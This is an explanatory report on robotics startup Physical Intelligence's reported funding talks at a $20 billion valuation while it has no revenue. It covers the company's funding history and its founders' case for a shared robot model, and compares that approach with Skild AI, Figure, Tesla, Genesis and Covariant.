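# Physical Intelligence's reported funding talks at a $20 billion valuation

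## What was reported, and what Physical Intelligence is

Physical Intelligence is a San Francisco company that develops AI models to control robots built by other companies. University researchers and former Google DeepMind staff founded it in 2024. On 27 October 2026, Bloomberg reported that the company was in talks to raise at least $1 billion in a funding round that would value the company at about $20 billion. Bloomberg's sources also said that Physical Intelligence had no revenue yet.

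### The October 2026 reports

Rebecca Torrence and Natasha Mascarenhas wrote the Bloomberg story, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter. A day later, the technology news site The Next Web published *Physical Intelligence in talks at $20bn with no revenue yet* (Dina, 2026), which repeated Bloomberg's terms and noted that the site had not independently verified them. The second article therefore does not corroborate the first on price, since everything in both about the price comes from Bloomberg's unnamed sources.

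By that account, the round would nearly double the company's valuation from the $11.5 billion set by a financing earlier in 2026. Avenir and Lux Capital, both already shareholders, were in talks to lead. A lead investor negotiates a round's terms and usually puts in the most money. Existing shareholders tend to know a company better than outsiders, which lends support to a price they are willing to pay. But they also gain on paper when a new round raises the value of their shares, so an outside lead would have been a more independent test of the valuation.

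Bloomberg's *Robotics Startup Physical Intelligence Valued at $5.6 Billion* (2025) already described Lux as an existing investor. Avenir's first investment is harder to date. The investor list on Physical Intelligence's website in spring 2026 does not include Avenir, but it also omits Index Ventures and T. Rowe Price, which Bloomberg's sources had placed in the 2025 round.

On 13 October, the company opened its latest models to outside developers through the Pi API beta, a test version of an online service. Bloomberg's sources said this had increased investors' interest and gave it as a reason for the timing of the talks.

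Physical Intelligence's lack of revenue, like the $20 billion valuation, comes only from reports. A private company need not publish accounts, and Sacra's *Physical Intelligence*, a profile from a firm that researches private companies, also describes the lack of revenue only as reported. Partner companies already use the models to fold laundry and pack orders, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *Physical Intelligence* (2026). If both accounts are right, those partners had not been paying. Competitors such as Skild AI quote run-rate revenue, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. A firm that bills $1 million in its latest month can quote a run rate of $12 million, even if it earned far less over the past twelve months. Physical Intelligence has no reported figure for either run-rate revenue or actual revenue over a year.

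As of 5 December 2026, the round was still under discussion, and no report had appeared of a closing, a change in terms or a denial. On 27 October, Sacra recorded the financing as not final. On 23 November, the *Physical Intelligence* page on DefiLlama, a financial data site, still listed a May 2026 round as the company's latest and estimated its value at $12.32 billion.

*Physical Intelligence Stock*, from Nasdaq Private Market, a marketplace for shares in private firms, lists an estimated price of $516.88 a share for 11 November and a last trade at $234. Without the number of shares, neither price can be converted into a company valuation to compare with the reported $20 billion.

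### A supplier of models for other firms' robots

AI Engineer's *Physical Intelligence* names seven founders. Karol Hausman, the chief executive, was a staff research scientist at Google DeepMind. Sergey Levine is a professor at the University of California, Berkeley, and Chelsea Finn researches robot learning at Stanford. Lachy Groom is a former executive at the payments company Stripe. The other three are Adnan Esmail, Brian Ichter and Quan Vuong. The company's website listed about sixty people in spring 2026, a small staff for a company valued in the billions.

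The founders chose to build the software that controls how a robot moves and to leave the hardware to other companies. *The Physical Intelligence Layer* (Physical Intelligence, 2026), a post by the company, explains this choice by comparing robotics with language software. A developer whose app needs to understand text can use an existing language model instead of training one. "Robotics is not like this, yet," the post says, because a developer with an idea for a robot has no equivalent model to use and must build most of the system. Physical Intelligence wants to supply that model. Tesla, with its Optimus humanoid, and Figure AI instead develop the robot's body and software together.

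The main product in this plan is a robot foundation model, a large AI model trained on data from many robots and tasks and meant as a common starting point for many applications. Customers would adapt it by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of data for one task or one robot. Physical Intelligence's models are mostly vision-language-action models, or VLAs, which take in camera images and a written instruction, such as a request to pack chocolates into a box, and output robot movements. A VLA trained on a single robot for a single job would hardly count as a foundation model, because that term refers to broad training and intended reuse, while "VLA" describes a model's inputs and outputs.

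The Robot Report's *Physical Intelligence raises $600M to advance robot foundation models* (2025) quotes an earlier description by Sacra of how the system works. The robot streams color-and-depth images to the company's software, which converts them and a record of the robot's recent movements into tokens, the small numerical units that such models process. A transformer, the type of neural network behind today's chatbots, then processes the tokens and the instruction. It had 3 to 5 billion parameters at the time, which are the numbers adjusted during training. The model predicts the robot's next 50 steps in about a tenth of a second, and another layer of software turns the prediction into commands for that particular robot's joints, within limits on force and speed. Predicting in batches lets an arm keep moving while the model computes the next steps. Delay is still a problem because a batch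 that arrives late is based on outdated images. In June 2025 the company published a method for keeping movements fast and precise under such delays.

The first of these models, π0 (pronounced "pi-zero"), started from an existing vision-language model, which had already learned to relate pictures to words. It produces movement using flow matching, which refines random numbers over several passes into a smooth sequence of motor commands. In January 2025 the company published an alternative, FAST, which encodes movements as tokens so that a model can generate them one after another, as a language model generates text. The company reported that FAST made training five times faster. In February 2025 it released π0 with open weights, so anyone can download and run the model.

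The company has had research, not sales, to show investors, and several of its releases came out around the times it was raising money. It presented π0 on 31 October 2024, within days of its second funding round. It published π\*0.6, a model that improves through practice on the job, on 17 November 2025, three days before Bloomberg reported the third round. The Pi API beta came two weeks before the October 2026 story, and it is the only one of these releases that anyone close to the talks has linked to the fundraising. The company published a dozen research posts between October 2024 and March 2026, so some were bound to fall near a funding round.

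### Funding history

Young companies raise money by selling new shares in rounds, first a seed round, then Series A, Series B and so on. The price of a round can be given as a pre-money valuation, which is the agreed value of the company before the new cash arrives, or as a post-money valuation, which is that value plus the new cash. The new investors' stake is the money they put in divided by the post-money valuation.

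Physical Intelligence raised $400 million in a 2024 round that DefiLlama lists at a $2 billion valuation and Sacra at $2.4 billion. Both figures are right, because only Sacra's includes the money raised. The new investors received one-sixth of the company.

Comparing a pre-money valuation with a post-money one distorts growth. Going from $2 billion in 2024 to the $5.6 billion that Bloomberg reported in November 2025 looks like a 2.8-fold rise, but the later figure includes $600 million of new cash and the earlier one excludes the $400 million raised in that round. Dividing the new pre-money valuation ($5 billion) by the old post-money valuation ($2.4 billion) gives a share price increase of about 2.1-fold, assuming the company issued no other shares in between.

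| Date | Round | Amount | Valuation | Lead investor | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | Seed | About $70 million | Not reported | None named | Sacra |
| November 2024 | Series A | $400 million | $2 billion pre-money, $2.4 billion post-money | None named | DefiLlama, Sacra |
| November 2025 | Series B | $600 million | $5.6 billion post-money | CapitalG | Bloomberg |
| 2026, probably May | Series C | About $1.05 billion | $11.5 billion, or $11 billion on DefiLlama | None named | Dina, DefiLlama |
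| October 2026, talks only | Not named | At least $1 billion | About $20 billion, kind not stated | Avenir and Lux Capital, in talks | Dina |

The four completed rounds total roughly $2.1 billion. Even for these, much of the detail comes from unnamed people. Two partners at CapitalG, Alphabet's independent growth fund, wrote publicly about why they backed the company in its Series B, but Bloomberg attributed the $5.6 billion valuation to sources who asked not to be identified.

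The Series C is the least documented round. Bloomberg's *AI Robotics Lab in Talks to Nab $1 Billion at $11 Billion Value* (2026), published on 27 March, described talks to raise about $1 billion at a valuation of more than $11 billion "including dollars raised", with Peter Thiel's Founders Fund set to take part. By late October, Bloomberg was treating that money as raised, at a valuation of $11.5 billion. Only DefiLlama gives a date for the round, 21 May 2026, and it cites no source. Its amounts for the earlier rounds are oddly exact ($69.65 million and $403.35 million) and may have been copied from filings. It also dates the Series B five weeks before the press reports, so the site may record when a company received the money.

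Two other pages cast some doubt on the May date. Nasdaq Private Market's funding history, on a page updated in November 2026, stops at the Series B. Komo's directory entry, *How much has Physical Intelligence raised?*, lists three confirmed rounds totaling about $1.07 billion and treats the Series C as still under discussion. Both are weak evidence against the date, because Nasdaq Private Market also gets the company's founding year wrong by a decade and Komo relied on the reports from March. May 2026 is the best date available, but it is uncertain. The valuation is also uncertain by half a billion dollars. The difference between pre-money and post-money valuations cannot explain that gap, because the round raised about $1 billion.

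Earlier reports of funding talks at this company have been fairly accurate. *Robotics Startup Discusses $2 Billion Valuation Months After Founding* (Mascarenhas, Palazzolo and Clark, 2024) reported that it wanted $300 million at a valuation of around $2 billion, and it raised $400 million at that valuation, pre-money. Mascarenhas is also one of the two reporters on the October 2026 story. In 2025 The Information reported talks at about $5 billion, and the Series B valued the company at $5 billion pre-money. The March 2026 report was also close. Three cases are not many, but they give some reason to expect a round near the reported terms if one closes. The lack of news since October is only weak evidence against this. If DefiLlama's date is right, the Series C closed eight weeks after Bloomberg first reported the talks, and by 5 December fewer than six weeks had passed since the latest story.

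Dina does not specify whether the $20 billion includes the new money. Bloomberg's stories of November 2025 and March 2026 both gave valuations that included the new money, so the $20 billion is more likely to be post-money, though the only evidence for this is Bloomberg's past practice.

Whether $20 billion is the pre-money or post-money valuation makes little difference if the company raises exactly $1 billion. If it is post-money, investors are valuing the existing company at $19 billion and buying 5% of it, at a share price about 65% above the last round's (taking $11.5 billion as that round's post-money valuation). If it is pre-money, they get about 4.8%, at a share price about 74% above the last round's. But the reported amount is "at least $1 billion", and the gap widens with a larger raise. If the company raises $3 billion at $20 billion post-money, the existing company is valued at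 $17 billion and the share price is about 48% above the last round's, compared with 74% if the $20 billion is pre-money.

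## The case for funding a shared robot model before it earns revenue

The founders of Physical Intelligence argue that one general model for robots would be worth far more than any single robot product, and that selling a product too early would make the general model harder to build. Founders usually hold large stakes in their companies, so Karol Hausman, Sergey Levine, Chelsea Finn, Lachy Groom and Quan Vuong stand to gain if investors accept this argument. The fullest version is in *Training General Robots for Any Task*, a podcast that the venture firm Sequoia Capital recorded around the end of 2025. Sequoia's Alfred Lin and Sonya Huang question Hausman and Tobi Springenberg, a researcher at Physical Intelligence. TMTPost's *机器人领域的OpenAI，来了？*, a Chinese trade article from October 2026, lists Sequoia among the company's investors, so the firm has an interest too.

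### Robots lack intelligence more than hardware

Hausman's argument starts with teleoperated robots, which a person controls. More than a decade ago, they could already clean an entire house. Hausman reasons that if the same arms and grippers can do the work with a person in control, robots must lack the software to do it alone. Better mechanical hands would let robots do more, but even robots with simple grippers still do less on their own than they can with a human operator.

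This is good evidence that mechanical ability is not what holds robots back in many household tasks. It has less bearing on price and durability, which also affect whether anyone buys a robot. Levine also acknowledged in Peterman's *Sergey Levine*, an interview that seems to date from 2026, that reliable, low-cost hardware matters a great deal and that much of the hardware researchers use comes from China.

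Hausman also explains why the software might be within reach now. Engineers first tried to write rules for every situation, but there were too many. They then trained separate models for perception, planning and control, but the system broke down at the handovers between them. Training a single network to turn camera images directly into movement removed those handovers but required more robot experience than anyone could collect. Vision-language-action models ease that shortage by using common sense learned from the internet.

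### One model for many companies

Physical Intelligence argues that without a ready-made model to build on, every robotics company repeats much of the same work. Construction, surgery and warehouse automation each "requires an entire company", according to *Frontier Models for Every Robot* (2026), the post that launched its API beta. A shared model would spread the cost of the hardest part of the work across all these companies.

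In Heater's *Sergey Levine on Why Real-World Data Will Define Physical AI* (2026), an interview by an automation trade association, Levine compares the shared model to the personal computer's general-purpose operating system, which let computers take whatever shape suited the task. He wants anyone with a new robot to be able to load the model, get "a respectable first attempt" and improve from there. Vuong expects a "Cambrian explosion" of specialized robotics companies, according to Y Combinator's *The GPT Moment for Robotics Is Here* (2026), and those companies would be the model's customers.

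A shared model would not remove all of the cost. The launch post lists finding the right use case and building the right hardware as separate problems. Customers also have to record demonstrations, because Levine told Peterman that a new robot generally still needs some data of its own. The saving comes from needing less of that data. Almond, a robot maker with early access, had its robot deburring metal parts after four days of work with the API, but Physical Intelligence does not say how long the job would have taken without it.

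The case also depends on data from many partners improving the model for all of them. The best early evidence is a project that Vuong led about a year before the company was founded. The team asked 33 other robotics laboratories for data they had collected on their own robots, trained one model on all of it and sent the model to a few of the laboratories to test. The tasks included routing cables and putting objects in drawers. The shared model's success rate was on average 50% higher than that of each laboratory's own system, Levine told Heater. That is a relative gain, such as a rise from 40% to 60%, so it does not show that the model was reliable enough for commercial work. But the laboratories had spent a long time tuning their own systems and ran the tests themselves, which makes the result more convincing than a developer's test of its own model.

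Later evidence from the company is more mixed. When it added data from the laundry-folding company Weave to its pre-training, Weave's robots needed less human help, but this shows a customer benefiting from its own data, not from other customers' data. Huang asked whether a robot that learns to press coffee grounds more gently also gets better at folding boxes. "In this specific case, no," Springenberg told Sequoia Capital, calling the method "a repeatable recipe" for now. Hausman sees more transfer in pre-training, where each larger run makes new tasks easier to add.

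The founders expect working robots to become the main source of data. A robot that does paid work collects data while it earns money, so Hausman calls the cost of that data "basically negative". Better models would allow more deployments, which would bring in more data. People in the field call this loop a data flywheel. It depends on varied work. Levine told Peterman that a million welds on a car assembly line would teach a model little except welding.

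In *Fully autonomous robots are much closer than you think*, a 2025 interview, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel objected that language models were already in wide use without any obvious flywheel, in which use of the models improves them. Levine answered that one arguably existed, since people study how the models perform and adjust them. He added that robots' mistakes are easier to learn from because anyone can see a badly folded shirt, while a person who gets a wrong answer from a chatbot may never notice.

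The flywheel also depends on customers sharing their data, and Levine concedes that robotics has no tradition of this. Gashero, an engineer interviewed by TMTPost, expects the companies with the best data to keep it to themselves, since a model trained on it would also serve their competitors.

### Why the founders resist choosing one product

Hausman says robotics startups often begin with a general vision and lose it. As soon as they pick an application, "you're kind of stuck". Engineers cut corners and build special-purpose fixes, and the startup becomes a warehouse-picking company, for example. Finn gives the same history in *The Robotics Revolution, with Physical Intelligence’s Cofounder Chelsea Finn*. Physical Intelligence's bet works only "if you resist every commercial pressure pushing you toward specialization", according to The Generalist, a newsletter and podcast that interviewed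 Hausman in 2026.

Hausman names no company that got stuck in this way and might otherwise have built something general. Levine's example is self-driving. In the 1990s engineers hoped to avoid the hard parts by putting magnetic sensors along highways, but such schemes kept failing because of pedestrians and debris. Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company, made progress by taking on the messy streets of San Francisco. Its progress is a good argument for facing difficult conditions early, but it gives little support for putting off the choice of an application, because Waymo chose driving and stuck to it.

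Keeping the model general leaves investors without a commercial timeline. Asked what the company would sell, Hausman told Sequoia Capital "we don't know yet" and mentioned models, complete systems and robots as possibilities. He said commercialization would come after the technology was general and easy to deploy. Groom gave TechCrunch no timeline either in January 2026. When Heater asked whether backers understood that this would take a long time, Levine said yes, and argued that a general model had far more potential than small improvements to warehouse robots. The API beta has since partly settled what the company will sell, without committing it to one application.

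Levine does see a drawback to waiting. Robots could be put to use sooner in structured jobs, such as repetitive work among trained staff, but the model would learn less from each hour of work. Homes offer far more variety, but robots there must be much safer and more competent. The company's box-folding robot at a chocolate factory and its coffee robot at the office are small experiments between these extremes, and Levine does not present them as serious commercial efforts.

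### What more money would buy

Groom told TechCrunch in January 2026 that there was "no limit" to what the company could usefully spend. More money pays for more computing and for the robots and operators that produce data. Levine has long argued that researchers exaggerate the difficulty of collecting real-world data. In his view, it is no harder than building a house or a bridge, and it looks impossible mainly to academics, who have small budgets and do not enjoy the work. Levine told Patel that building a robot foundation model is "more like the Apollo program than it is a science experiment".

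Even so, Levine wants to scale up in stages. When Patel asked why the company did not immediately hire a hundred times as many robot operators, Levine replied that more of the same data would teach robots more tasks, but that the company did not yet know which data would make them fast, robust and able to handle rare situations. He told Heater he plans to increase the data perhaps tenfold, do the research that the new scale makes possible, and then increase it again. Hausman reported a similar limit on the three tasks used for π\*0.6. Performance leveled off when the company kept collecting demonstrations in the same way, so it turned to letting robots learn from practice.

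Groom's remark can still be right if much of the money goes to experiments, since a single new training method may need thousands of trials on real robots. But nobody can yet calculate how much progress another $1 billion would buy. Levine told Peterman that robotics had not reached the stage where a larger model brings a predictable improvement.

### The analogy with language models

Physical Intelligence has compared its work to language models since its first release. Its *π0* (2024) points out that general language models replaced specialized language software because broad training made them better at the specialized tasks. Like language models, the company's models are pre-trained for general knowledge before any fine-tuning, and developers can access them through an API. π0 also builds on Gemma, an open language model from Google.

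The comparison with language models is weakest on data supply. Language models learned from the web, and the 2024 post acknowledges that there is "no such treasure trove" for robots. In 2025 Levine estimated that the company's robot data was 10 to 100 times smaller than the datasets used to train models on text and images together. He does not know whether robots will need as much data as those models, and thinks it is more useful to ask how much they need before the flywheel can start.

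Errors are also a bigger problem for robots than for chatbots. Early versions of ChatGPT were useful despite their errors because people could rephrase a question until the answer was good enough. Levine told Peterman that a robot needing this much attention loses most of its value, and he named reliability as the most likely reason for humanoid robots to take longer than he expects. Hausman is less worried and told Sequoia Capital that 95% reliability is fine for many tasks. But his example, a robot that folds one item in a hundred badly, is 99% reliable. At 95%, it would fold one item in twenty badly, which a family might tolerate but a commercial laundry probably would not.

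Varied hardware has been less of an obstacle than Levine expected. The model outputs a list of about 38 numbers for every robot, with zeros in the positions a simpler robot does not use, and identifies the robot it is controlling from the camera images. Even so, a robotics developer generally has to collect new training data for each make of robot, while a developer using a language model does not have to do this for each make of computer.

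Y Combinator reports that the Physical Intelligence team calls this early stage the "GPT-1 moment" for robotics. OpenAI released GPT-1 in 2018, more than four years before ChatGPT, so a similar pace would put a mass-market product several years away.

### Levine's forecasts for household robots

In 2025 Patel pressed Levine for a median estimate of when a robot could run a house without human help, and Levine said five years, or about 2030. He was more interested in when the flywheel would start, and hoped robots would be doing some useful job for real customers within one or two years. That nearer forecast has held up fairly well, if we count robots that still need occasional human help. Hausman had expected the first commercial deployment to take about five years, but it happened by the end of 2025.

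Levine later told Peterman that robots might start producing useful data at work "now or next year" in structured jobs, and in a few more years, "but probably not like a decade", in less structured ones such as housework. This is hard to reconcile with a complete robot housekeeper by 2030, because if robots only begin working in homes a few years after 2026, they would have very little time to go from first attempts to running the house.

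Lin and Patel raised the history of self-driving cars, which took well over a decade to get from impressive demonstrations to regular service. Levine answers that AI systems now understand their surroundings far better than they did in 2009. He adds that a robot can drop a plate, clean up and learn from it, while a car's mistakes may kill someone. Hausman agrees but concedes that a model for every kind of physical work may prove harder to build than one for driving.

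### What would have to be true

The founders' case depends on several questions that evidence can answer:

- How much new data does the model need for an unfamiliar robot or task, compared with a specialist model trained from scratch, and does the amount fall with each release?
- Does one customer's data improve results for customers with different robots and jobs? The company could test this by training the same model with and without the other customers' data.
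- How much human help does a robot need per hour of paid work, and is it little enough for deployments to cover the cost of the data they produce?
- Will robotics companies upload their most valuable data, and will they keep paying once they have finished testing?
- Can the company predict how much a tenfold increase in data and computing will improve its models, and do the results match?
- Do companies that start with one application really stay confined to it? If several of them expand into many kinds of work, the main reason for postponing sales disappears.

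## The case for earning revenue or building the whole robot first

Skild AI, Figure AI, Tesla and Genesis AI also want general-purpose robots, but they disagree with Physical Intelligence about what has to come first. Skild sells to customers now and expects that work to improve its model. Figure, Tesla and Genesis design the robot's body together with the model that controls it.

### Skild AI's argument for deploying early

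Deepak Pathak and Abhinav Gupta, both professors at Carnegie Mellon University, founded Skild in Pittsburgh in 2023. Its technical goal is close to Physical Intelligence's, but it relies less on teleoperation. In The Next Web's *The “GPT moment” for robots is already here* (2026), Gupta gives the company's motto as "any task, any hardware, one brain" and argues that no single task or type of robot produces enough data to train a foundation model. Skild's model learns first from videos of people and then practices in simulation because, as Gupta points out, watching Roger Federer play isn't enough to learn to play like him. Skild uses a small amount of data from real robots to prepare the model for each job.

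The companies differ most on when to start selling. Skild AI says in its September 2026 post *The Hidden Pillar of Robotics* that "you cannot leave deployment until the end." Somebody has to install a robot, repair it and update it when the customer's process changes, and Skild thinks a company understands these problems only once it has to solve them.

One of its examples is cooking eggs. Skild's model took a week to cook its first egg and another two months to cook different eggs reliably in different kitchens. A video of the first success would have looked much like a video of the finished system. Another example is a factory line with ten stations, where the slowest station sets the pace for the rest. A robot on that line that is 99.9% accurate but ten times too slow is useless, and a laboratory that measures only accuracy could miss the problem for a long time.

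Skild also credits deployment with the idea for S1, the model it released in August 2026. Factories kept changing their parts and layouts, and each change meant collecting more data and retraining the model. S1 can instead take a single video of the new task as a prompt, with no further training. Gupta said that in tests at Nvidia's Houston factory, S1 reached 98.9% accuracy with three hours of data, while the earlier model had needed three days to reach 95% (Crow, 2026, *Skild AI plans real-world deployment of its S1 general-purpose robot brain*).

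Sergey Levine has said that a million welds would teach a model little except welding, which is an obvious objection to this plan. Skild partly agrees. It says more examples of a motion that a robot has already mastered add little to that robot's own performance, but can help a general model that is learning from many different jobs. That makes variety among the customers more important than their number. Skild has not published a measurement of how much its general model gains from this data, so its claim is about as well supported as Physical Intelligence's flywheel.

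Physical Intelligence agrees that deployment is hard. The passage Dina quotes from its API launch post begins, "Real-world robotic applications are not easy." But Physical Intelligence wants other companies to do most of that work, using its model. It also expects companies that commit to a product early to get stuck with it. So far Skild doesn't fit that description well, because its customers use robots for deliveries, inspection, security, cooking and assembly. Still, ten months of sales is too short to tell whether paying customers will pull Skild's engineers away from the general model.

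### What the $100 million counts

Skild announced in September 2026 that it had passed $100 million in "annual revenue run rate", ten months after its first commercial deployment. If Skild calculated that figure by annualizing a single month's revenue, it earned about $8.3 million that month. Its revenue for all of 2025 was around $30 million, according to The Next Web's *Skild AI hit $100M in run-rate revenue selling robots a brain*.

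It is unclear how much of the $100 million will recur. Skild's headline uses ARR, which usually stands for annual recurring revenue, meaning payments, such as subscriptions, that the seller expects to continue. The Next Web and Crow describe the revenue as recurring, but the text of Skild's post does not use that word, and a run rate can include one-off sales, such as equipment.

The timing of the 2025 revenue is also odd. Counting back ten months from September 2026 puts the first commercial deployment around November 2025. If all of the $30 million came after that, Skild was already earning at a rate of about $180 million a year, well above the $100 million figure it announced the following September. More likely, some of the money came from pilots or development contracts that Skild does not count as commercial deployment. The $100 million may include similar contracts.

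Skild attributes 10% of the total to "Mobility" and 4% to "Fetch solutions", but does not say what kinds of work make up the rest. It also does not separate software from hardware and services, or say whether the run rate counts signed contracts or only work it has already billed. It describes its 60-plus customers as "paying", so it has received at least some of the money.

In April 2026 Skild bought the robotics division of Zebra Technologies, formerly Fetch Robotics, which makes mobile robots for warehouses. Fetch accounts for only 4% of the $100 million, or $4 million, so the acquisition did little to inflate Skild's sales growth. It does mean that Skild's revenue can include hardware. Skild planned to support the Fetch robots already in warehouses and to sell new ones, according to *Skild acquires Fetch Robotics assets from Zebra* (Oitzman, 2026). Pathak told Oitzman that the main reason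 for the deal was the Fetch team's years of deployment experience. Skild AI (2026) also expected the deal to provide more varied training data.

A rough calculation suggests that Skild sells more than software licenses. The Next Web reports that Skild's software runs on "hundreds of robots". Revenue of $100 million a year would be $200,000 per robot with 500 robots, and about $110,000 with 900. Many industrial robot arms cost less than that to buy outright. A robot that covers several shifts might justify such a price, but a simpler explanation is that the revenue includes equipment, installation and custom engineering. TBPN Digest's *Skild AI raises $1.4B at $14B valuation* (2026) reports that Pathak described the business in January as licensing software as a service to robot makers and to companies that use robots.

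### Who Skild's customers are

The number of companies using Skild's software rose from eight early in 2026 to more than 60 by September, an average of at most about $1.7 million a year each. Skild declined to name the customers that Pathak described to Bloomberg, which were cafes in Japan and warehouses in the United States. Its own post names several large companies, but they are at different stages:

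- With Nvidia and Foxconn, Skild is deploying two-armed robots that assemble Nvidia's Blackwell computing systems.
- At Sumitomo Wiring Systems, it is "working towards" automating the manufacture of wire harnesses, the bundles of cables used in cars and other machines.
- With the Japanese trading company Mitsui & Co., it is piloting robots in commercial kitchens.

Nvidia is also an investor in Skild and provides the computing technology on which Skild trained S1. An investor's order is weaker evidence of demand than one from a company with no stake in Skild's success, although an investor can be a real customer and a factory that builds AI computers is a demanding place to test a robot. Samsung, LG and Schneider Electric are shareholders too. Sacra's *Skild AI* treats such investors as a route to customers, and Skild has not said how much of its revenue comes from them.

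The $100 million is good evidence that companies will pay for robots that do useful work with learned software, but much weaker evidence of demand for a general model sold separately, which is what Physical Intelligence offers through its API. A warehouse operator who buys a working system may not care whether its model can also do unrelated tasks. Gupta said S1, Skild's most general model, will not be ready for customers to install until 2027. Most of the revenue must therefore have come from earlier models that needed more data for each job. Skild reports that S1 succeeds at 66% of tasks it has not seen before, a rate few factories would accept without further work.

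Skild's partnerships with robot makers are a closer test of Physical Intelligence's plan. ABB Robotics, Universal Robots and Mobile Industrial Robots have agreed to build Skild's model into their machines. If those companies pay for each robot they ship, Skild will have shown that a model supplier can earn money without running every installation itself. Skild has not separately reported revenue from these agreements.

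### Why some companies design the body and model together

Plugging in a cable takes a person about two seconds. Voss (2026) explains in *Genesis AI Raises $500M to Rethink Robot Learning* that a robot has to find the connector, grip it, line it up, detect resistance, adjust the angle and recognize the click. Several of those steps depend on the robot's body as much as on its model.

Sensors come first because a model can learn only from what they record. In the last few millimeters of the task, the robot's fingers may hide the plug from the camera, and a person would rely on touch. If the robot has no touch sensors, its training data contains no direct record of the plug's resistance, and more video will not add one.

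The shape of a robot's hand affects how useful human demonstrations are. People hold a cable with several fingers and turn it slightly as they push. Engineers have to translate this movement into one that a two-finger gripper can make, which loses some of the detail. A robot hand with the size and joints of a human one can follow the original movement more closely.

Delay matters most once the plug touches the socket. If the plug slips while the robot is still acting on old images, the correction may come too late or push in the wrong direction. A company that designs the whole robot can shorten this delay and train the model with the exact delay that remains. A supplier of models for many robots has to handle a different delay on each one.

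Genesis AI has built its whole development process around these problems. An operator wears a glove that records detailed hand movements, and the company pairs the glove with a human-sized robot hand. The recordings are used to train GENE-26.5, a model announced in May 2026. The model then practices in Genesis World, the company's open-source simulator, before it controls Eno, a robot on wheels. When Eno fails at something that worked in simulation, Genesis can correct the simulator, retrain the model or change the hand. A company that uses another firm's robot can also correct its simulator or retrain its model, but it has to ask the manufacturer to change the hand.

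Physical Intelligence replies with Hausman's point that existing robots can already clean a house when a person controls them. This is convincing for tidying and folding, where the operator can see nearly everything that matters. It is less so for inserting connectors and other tight fits, because an operator watching through a camera usually can't feel the contact either. A shared model also has less to gain from unusual sensors, because if only a few customers' robots can sense touch, most of its training data will lack that information.

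Gupta also objects that data from a single type of hardware is not enough. Figure's answer is to collect data from people. Koetsier (2026) reports in *Figure CEO Brett Adcock* that the company's Index platform has gathered 37.5 million videos and receives uploads from 210,000 people a week in 112 countries. Figure also takes in data from 51 outside producers. A humanoid body should make such videos easier to learn from, but collecting them does not require Figure's robot, and a rival with enough money could gather similar ones. Brett Adcock, Figure's chief executive, has said that the company is "largely constrained by data and compute", which is close to what Physical Intelligence's founders believe about robotics in general.

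### What Figure, Tesla and Genesis have deployed

Figure has the longest record with customers. It delivered its Figure 02 humanoid to a paying customer in December 2024 (Demaitre, 2024, *Figure AI ships Figure 02 humanoid robots to a paying customer*). *BMW deploys Figure 03 humanoid for Spartanburg logistics*, from Humanoid.guide, reports that Figure 02 also ran for more than 1,250 hours in a trial at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, and loaded more than 90,000 parts. That is about 125 ten-hour shifts at an average of 72 parts an hour. The targets were an 84-second cycle, more than 99% correct placement and no human intervention. Humanoid.guide does not report how close the robot came to these targets, and without the number of interventions, the hours are weak evidence of how much labor it saved.

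In June 2026 BMW Group (2026) announced a new project at the plant with the next model, Figure 03. Automotive Logistics' *Figuring out humanoid logistics at Spartanburg* reports that the robot places parts on a trolley, which an automated vehicle takes to workers on the assembly line. A BMW spokesperson told the magazine that BMW was integrating the robot into real production logistics. BMW's own announcement is more cautious. It says that Figure is demonstrating the robot and that development is still under way at the plant and at Figure.

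Figure has built far more robots than these projects need. Koetsier reports that by November 2026 it had made its 1,000th Figure 03, at a cost 90% below the previous model's. That month Adcock said that "well over a thousand" robots were on Figure's own campus, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Leader spotlight* (2026). Figure therefore seems to have kept most of the robots it made, presumably for testing and data collection. The lower cost is a real manufacturing achievement, but it isn't evidence of sales. Apart from BMW, the only customer that Modern Robotics & A.I. names is the retail group Catalyst Brands.

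Figure's larger target is homes, where its results are mixed. In September 2026 it reported that its robots had completed 237 of 420 household trials, or 56%, in 30 homes where they had not trained. These results are more informative than most robot videos because they include failures, although Figure ran the trials itself. Two months later Adcock said he hoped, but did not promise, that a Figure robot could do several hours of chores in any home within six months. He said sales to consumers would have to wait until the robots were reliable and safe.

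Tesla has shown less. It presented its first Optimus prototypes in 2022. In November 2026 Elon Musk, its chief executive, said that most humanoid demonstrations were staged and promised an authentic one of Optimus within a month or two. Modern Robotics & A.I. gives no deployment or sales figures for the robot. Tesla could use Optimus in its own factories before it finds outside customers, which is an advantage of building the whole machine. But an outside customer's order would be better evidence that the robot is worth its price.

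Genesis is at an earlier stage. It unveiled Eno in June 2026 and raised $500 million in November, and Voss mentions no customers or sales. Genesis has not published an independent test of how well skills carry over from its simulator to new tasks on the real robot. Its strategy also extends beyond building the whole robot, since it hopes its models will run inside a wide range of robots, according to Dina (2026), in *Genesis AI is in talks to raise about $500m*. If it succeeds, it will compete directly with Physical Intelligence and also have its own robot to learn from.

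### The precedent of Covariant

Covariant tried to build a general model for robots several years before any of these companies. Berkeley professor Pieter Abbeel and three younger researchers founded it in 2017. Physical Intelligence's founders know its history well, because Levine once worked in Abbeel's laboratory and Abbeel helped supervise Chelsea Finn's doctorate.

Covariant wanted to build a shared "brain" for robots but began with a single job, picking items out of bins in warehouses. Warehouses offered paying customers and a great variety of objects, so the company could earn money while its robots collected training data. In March 2024 it announced RFM-1, a robot foundation model with 8 billion parameters, trained on text, images, video, robot movements and sensor readings. RFM-1 could generate a short video of the likely result of a robot's movement, which let it compare several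 options before acting.

Five months later Amazon hired Abbeel and two of the other founders, Peter Chen and Rocky Duan, along with about a quarter of Covariant's staff. It also took a non-exclusive license to Covariant's models, so Covariant could keep using them and license them to others. Covariant's remaining employees continued to serve its warehouse customers. In December 2025 Amazon put Abbeel in charge of its research on frontier AI models, a much broader job than warehouse robotics.

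Covariant is the best available example of the early specialization that Hausman warns against. It took seven years to announce a foundation model, and its customers still mostly wanted picking. But the technology improved greatly over those years, and a company that did only research during that time might have run out of money before large models became practical. Covariant's deployments at least gave it data that few other robotics companies had.

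The precedent is also a warning for Skild, because Covariant's founders left even though the company had customers and a stream of real-world data. Skild works on many more applications and has raised over $2 billion, while Covariant raised a little over $220 million. Physical Intelligence is similarly well funded, so it is under less pressure than Covariant was to accept a deal like Amazon's.

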